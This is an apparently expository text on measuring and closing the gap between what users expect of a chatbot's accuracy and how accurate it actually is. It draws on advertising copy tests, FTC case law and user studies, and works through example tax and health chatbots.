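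A deployer can also estimate how often its chatbot makes errors without predicting individual errors. If the company that offers Tax Expert has accountants check 500 randomly chosen answers and they find 30 errors, the error rate is probably between 4% and 8%. The company can then decide what to promise and which questions to send to a person.

Some errors will remain, and someone has to pay for them. Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year, and one answer in 1,000 costs a customer $650. Honouring all 100 wrong answers would cost the airline $65,000, or 65 cents per question. If that is too expensive, the chatbot isn't accurate enough for the job. The airline can treat the expense as a running cost, whereas each of the 100 customers would otherwise face an unexpected loss of $650.

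The objection is stronger when a customer has no good reason to believe the answer. If someone coaxes Tax Expert into promising a million-dollar refund, relying on that promise is unreasonable, so a claim like Moffatt's would fail.

If a developer replaces its model overnight and the new one gets more tax returns involving two states wrong, a tax company that uses the model may not have been careless. Its customers will still have relied on its advertisements, so the company should compensate them and then recover the money from the developer. Recovering it will be easier if the company's contract requires the developer to give notice of such changes, which would also give the company time to repeat its tests.

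## Designing and testing a product for accurate user beliefs

A tax company that tests its chatbot learns how often the answers are right. To know whether it misleads customers, the company also has to find out how often customers expect the answers to be right. The difference between the two rates is the belief gap, which can vary greatly from task to task.

Suppose Tax Expert's customers read "95% accurate" and expect that rate on every kind of question. On 900 questions about simple returns, they expect 45 wrong answers and get 9. On 100 questions about two-state returns, they expect 5 and get 40. Over all 1,000 questions, they expect 50 wrong answers and get 49, so a company that asked them only about overall accuracy would conclude that their beliefs were almost exactly right.

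If customers ask *n* questions of one kind, expect a success rate *e* and get a rate *a*, then

unexpected errors = *n*(*e* − *a*).

Two-state customers get 100 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 35 errors they did not expect. The company can multiply this number by the harm of one error to decide which gap to close first. A negative result means customers underestimate the product and may give up useful help. The company should record that loss separately, because a pleasant surprise for one customer doesn't compensate another for a tax penalty.

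The weighting sets priorities but is not a legal test, since a false belief can be material even if it costs the customer nothing.

### The copy test

A belief gap doesn't show what caused it, since customers may have got their expectations from the news or another chatbot. To measure what an advertisement adds, researchers run an experiment called a copy test. Andrews and Maronick (1995), in *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation*, describe the methods the FTC accepts. A careful test of the "Get your taxes right in minutes" advertisement would go like this:

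1. Recruit likely customers and randomly show them either the advertisement or a control version without the disputed claim.
2. Begin with open questions, such as "What does this advertisement tell you about the product?"
3. Move on to closed questions, such as "Does it suggest that the product gets two-state returns right?", and allow "don't know" as an answer.
4. Ask about a plausible claim that the advertisement doesn't make, to find out how many people say yes to anything.
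5. Subtract the control group's rate from the other group's.

The open questions come first because a closed question can put the claim into people's heads.

Suppose 38% of the people who see the advertisement take away the false claim, and so do 12% of the control group. Subtracting gives a net figure of 26 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way if each group has 200 people. This estimate is cautious because some people in the control group may remember the claim from seeing the real advertisement earlier.

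The result depends on the control. If the control version still calls the product Tax Expert, subtracting its result also subtracts any effect of the name. In a case about Aspercreme, a pain-relief cream without aspirin, 17% of people who saw its advertisement thought it contained aspirin, compared with 1% for a rival called Mobisyl. The tax company should therefore also test a version with a neutral name.

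Courts have not set a fixed percentage of consumers that an advertisement must mislead to count as deceptive. In *Firestone Tire Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973), Firestone's own survey found that 15.3% of tyre buyers thought the slogan "The Safe Tire" meant that every tyre was free from defects or safe however they used it. The Sixth Circuit found it hard to overturn the FTC's decision if the advertisement misled "15% (or 10%)" of the public. The opinion doesn't mention a control group, so the advertisement itself may have misled fewer people. By the same reasoning, 26% after subtracting a control group's result would be strong evidence of deception.

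The percentages were higher in other cases. In a case about Kraft's cheese slices, 47% to 74% of people took away the disputed claims, compared with 0% to 30% in the control group. Stouffer had advertised frozen meals with "less than 1 gram of sodium", and 43% to 60% of people in the FTC's survey answered that the meals were low in sodium. That survey used a control question about sugar instead of a control advertisement, and the agency ruled that this was enough. Stouffer's own survey used a control advertisement that still suggested healthy eating, and the judge called it "a control that assured the outcome."

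Courts can be stricter when one company sues another over advertising. In one such case, the court said a control would likely be "indispensable". A company that tests its own advertisement should use one anyway, because without it the company can't tell which beliefs a new headline would change.

### What people conclude from one answer

Customers also form beliefs from the answers they get. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalise from one answer to a model's other abilities. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

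Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers focused on pairs that were likely to. They then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted revisions after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones.

A more capable model can serve people worse if they misjudge where its abilities end. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users may correctly give the first model only arithmetic questions but trust the second with all three kinds. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the first model gets all 100 of its questions right, and the second gets 200 out of 300 right.

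The researchers looked for this effect in real models by comparing the predicted beliefs with eight models' answers. A model scores higher when the beliefs anticipate success where it succeeds and doubt it where it fails, and the failures count for more as errors become more serious. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) for users who would rely on a model they thought more likely right than wrong, and worst (0.379) for users who needed 99% confidence.

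That last ranking means little because the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. All eight were low, which matters more. At the 99% threshold, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 therefore means that people would have given the model about a 60% chance of correctly answering questions it failed. The models are now old, and people made each estimate after seeing only one answer.

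One explanation, from *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), is that people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. In one experiment, 117 people repeatedly assigned mathematics problems to a human or an AI and saw the results. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of people ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

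People can also conclude too much from a strange mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Some answers reflected an understandable misreading of the question, while others were bizarre. Other parents had rated both sets equally useless. After the bizarre answers, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% after the understandable misreadings.

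Experience corrects users' beliefs about an AI system's accuracy only slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant that was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. They saw the correct answer after every question but changed their beliefs only about half as much as they should have according to probability theory. Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. People who thought the assistant was more accurate also let it answer more often.

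### Testing a message that varies

An advertiser can run a copy test by showing one finished advertisement to 400 people. A chatbot's messages vary between conversations, so the company can test a sample of conversations instead. It would draw them at random from real use, with users' consent, and add extra ones on rare but dangerous subjects. New participants would read the conversations and answer the same kinds of question as in an advertising test, while a control group would read versions without the chatbot's claims about itself.

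The sample has to be large enough to catch uncommon claims. If a chatbot exaggerates its abilities in 2% of conversations, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one such conversation (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Asking the model the same question several times will also catch claims it makes only occasionally.

An average over all users can hide a serious problem. Suppose Tax Expert falsely promises to file a return in 5% of conversations, and a net 60% of the people who read the promise believe it. Only 3% of all customers are misled, which is well below the figures in *Firestone*. But most of those who read the promise expect the chatbot to file their return, so the company should also report the 60%.

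No company can have people read every conversation, but a model can sort them first. Biswas and Lin used a model to label how users responded to chatbot answers. A human reviewer checked 200 replies the model had labelled as requests for evidence and 200 it had labelled as disputes, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. This check doesn't show how many requests and disputes the model missed, so a company that screens for false claims this way should also have someone read conversations the model didn't flag.

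The company should survey customers about their expectations before their first use, after a week and after a few months. It should include people who have stopped using the product, since those who stay may be the ones who had good results. After a model update, it should repeat the accuracy tests and the belief tests.

Companies already do part of this. In its transparency note for Copilot, Microsoft (2026) writes that it updates its evaluations each time the product changes, using both synthetic conversations and conversations with human testers. It broadly defines an application that performs well as one that "performs as users expect". But the note gives no figures for what users expect or how often Copilot fails at particular tasks, so readers cannot tell whether Copilot meets this definition.

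### Evidence for design measures

There is little direct evidence of how people behave when a product states a limit beside the question it affects. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of chatbots and mental health support, users and professionals wanted to learn a chatbot's limits before it refused to help.

The best evidence on error rates comes from *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, getting one, three or five wrong, and then saw a summary of the results. Participants could bid for a chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success.

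| Errors seen | Average bid | Expected winnings at the observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 30% | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 50% | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but their bids fell by only 6 cents even though the expected winnings fell by 20 cents. Dislike of gambling may explain some of the gap, and participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool. Since everyone saw both the errors and the summary, the experiment can't show the effect of a printed error rate alone. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, which is some evidence against Dreyfuss and Raux's explanation.

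The evidence for source links is stronger. Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise a study by Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. However, a link can raise trust in an answer that the source doesn't support. More detail can also make a tool harder to use, as Martin-Boyle and colleagues found when their own claim-by-claim display cluttered the screen.

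Highlighting doubtful words reduced overreliance in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, though people may also have followed fewer right answers.

Handing the user over to a person avoids having to explain a limit, but it has the least evidence behind it. Copilot, for example, ends a conversation and shows crisis services when it detects a risk of suicide, but Microsoft's note doesn't report how many people then contact them. Staying silent can partly substitute for a handover. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites work by Noti and Chen in which people made better decisions with an AI that advised them only when this was likely to help than with one that always gave advice.

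### A health chatbot from advertisement to answer

Suppose a company offers parents a chatbot called Well Guide. Its advertisement shows a mother beside a feverish child at night, with the headline "Know what's wrong, any time." The company has doctors check a sample of the chatbot's answers and asks new customers how many answers out of ten they expect to be right. The doctors also rate the harm of an error on a scale where 1 means a wasted trip to the pharmacy. The table gives the results per 1,000 questions.

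| Task | Questions | Expected right | Actually right | Unexpected errors | Harm of each | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining test results | 600 | 85% | 97% | 72 fewer than expected | – | Underestimated |
| Minor ailments | 300 | 90% | 80% | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Children's doses | 80 | 90% | 75% | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| Urgent symptoms | 20 | 90% | 70% | 4 | 200 | 800 |

Urgent symptoms make up only 2% of questions but are the most important problem. Although the harm ratings are rough, urgent symptoms would stay at the top of the list unless the doctors cut their rating from 200 to below 60.

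The company begins with the advertisement. In a copy test, 44% of parents who see it believe that Well Guide can reliably recognise an emergency, compared with 10% of the control group, a net difference of 34 percentage points. The company changes the headline to "Understand your family's test results" and adds, in type of the same size, "For urgent symptoms, call a nurse or an ambulance." The net difference falls to 4 points. The new headline also promotes the task that customers had underestimated. On the opening screen, the company replaces "Ask anything about your health" with "What would you like explained?"

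An honest notice about children's doses would read "We get 1 in 4 of these wrong." A company whose product is wrong that often should stop it from answering questions about them. Well Guide now replies with a link to the medicine's official dosing chart and a pharmacist's telephone number.

The company tests source links on answers about minor ailments by showing them to a random half of its users. Of every 300 answers, 240 are right and 60 are wrong. Users without links follow 216 of the right answers and 48 of the wrong ones, while users with links follow 204 and 30. The links therefore lead users to follow 12 fewer right answers and 18 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if following a wrong answer does at least two-thirds as much harm as following a right one does good. The company should also count the time users spend checking, which is 100 minutes over 300 questions if checking adds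 20 seconds to each, and the users who may leave because they find the links annoying.

Questions about urgent symptoms go to a nurse by telephone. The software flags 18 of the 20 urgent questions, along with 50 harmless ones. At $15 a call, the 68 calls cost $1,020. The chatbot would have got about 5 of those 18 urgent questions wrong, so the company pays about $190 for each wrong answer it avoids, assuming the nurses answer correctly. Fifty parents have an unnecessary call. Two parents with urgent questions still get the chatbot's answer, so the company can't promise that Well Guide will always detect an emergency. The company has to measure how long callers wait, because a parent who waits 40 minutes may go back to the chatbot.

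The company then tests a sample of Well Guide's conversations and finds that some replies to worried parents include the claim "I can tell you whether this is serious." The company blocks that claim and repeats the test.

Six months later, a new model gets 92% of minor ailments right, which is slightly better than new customers expect. Regular users who learned to distrust the old model may take much longer to notice, so the company surveys them separately and tells them which answers have improved.
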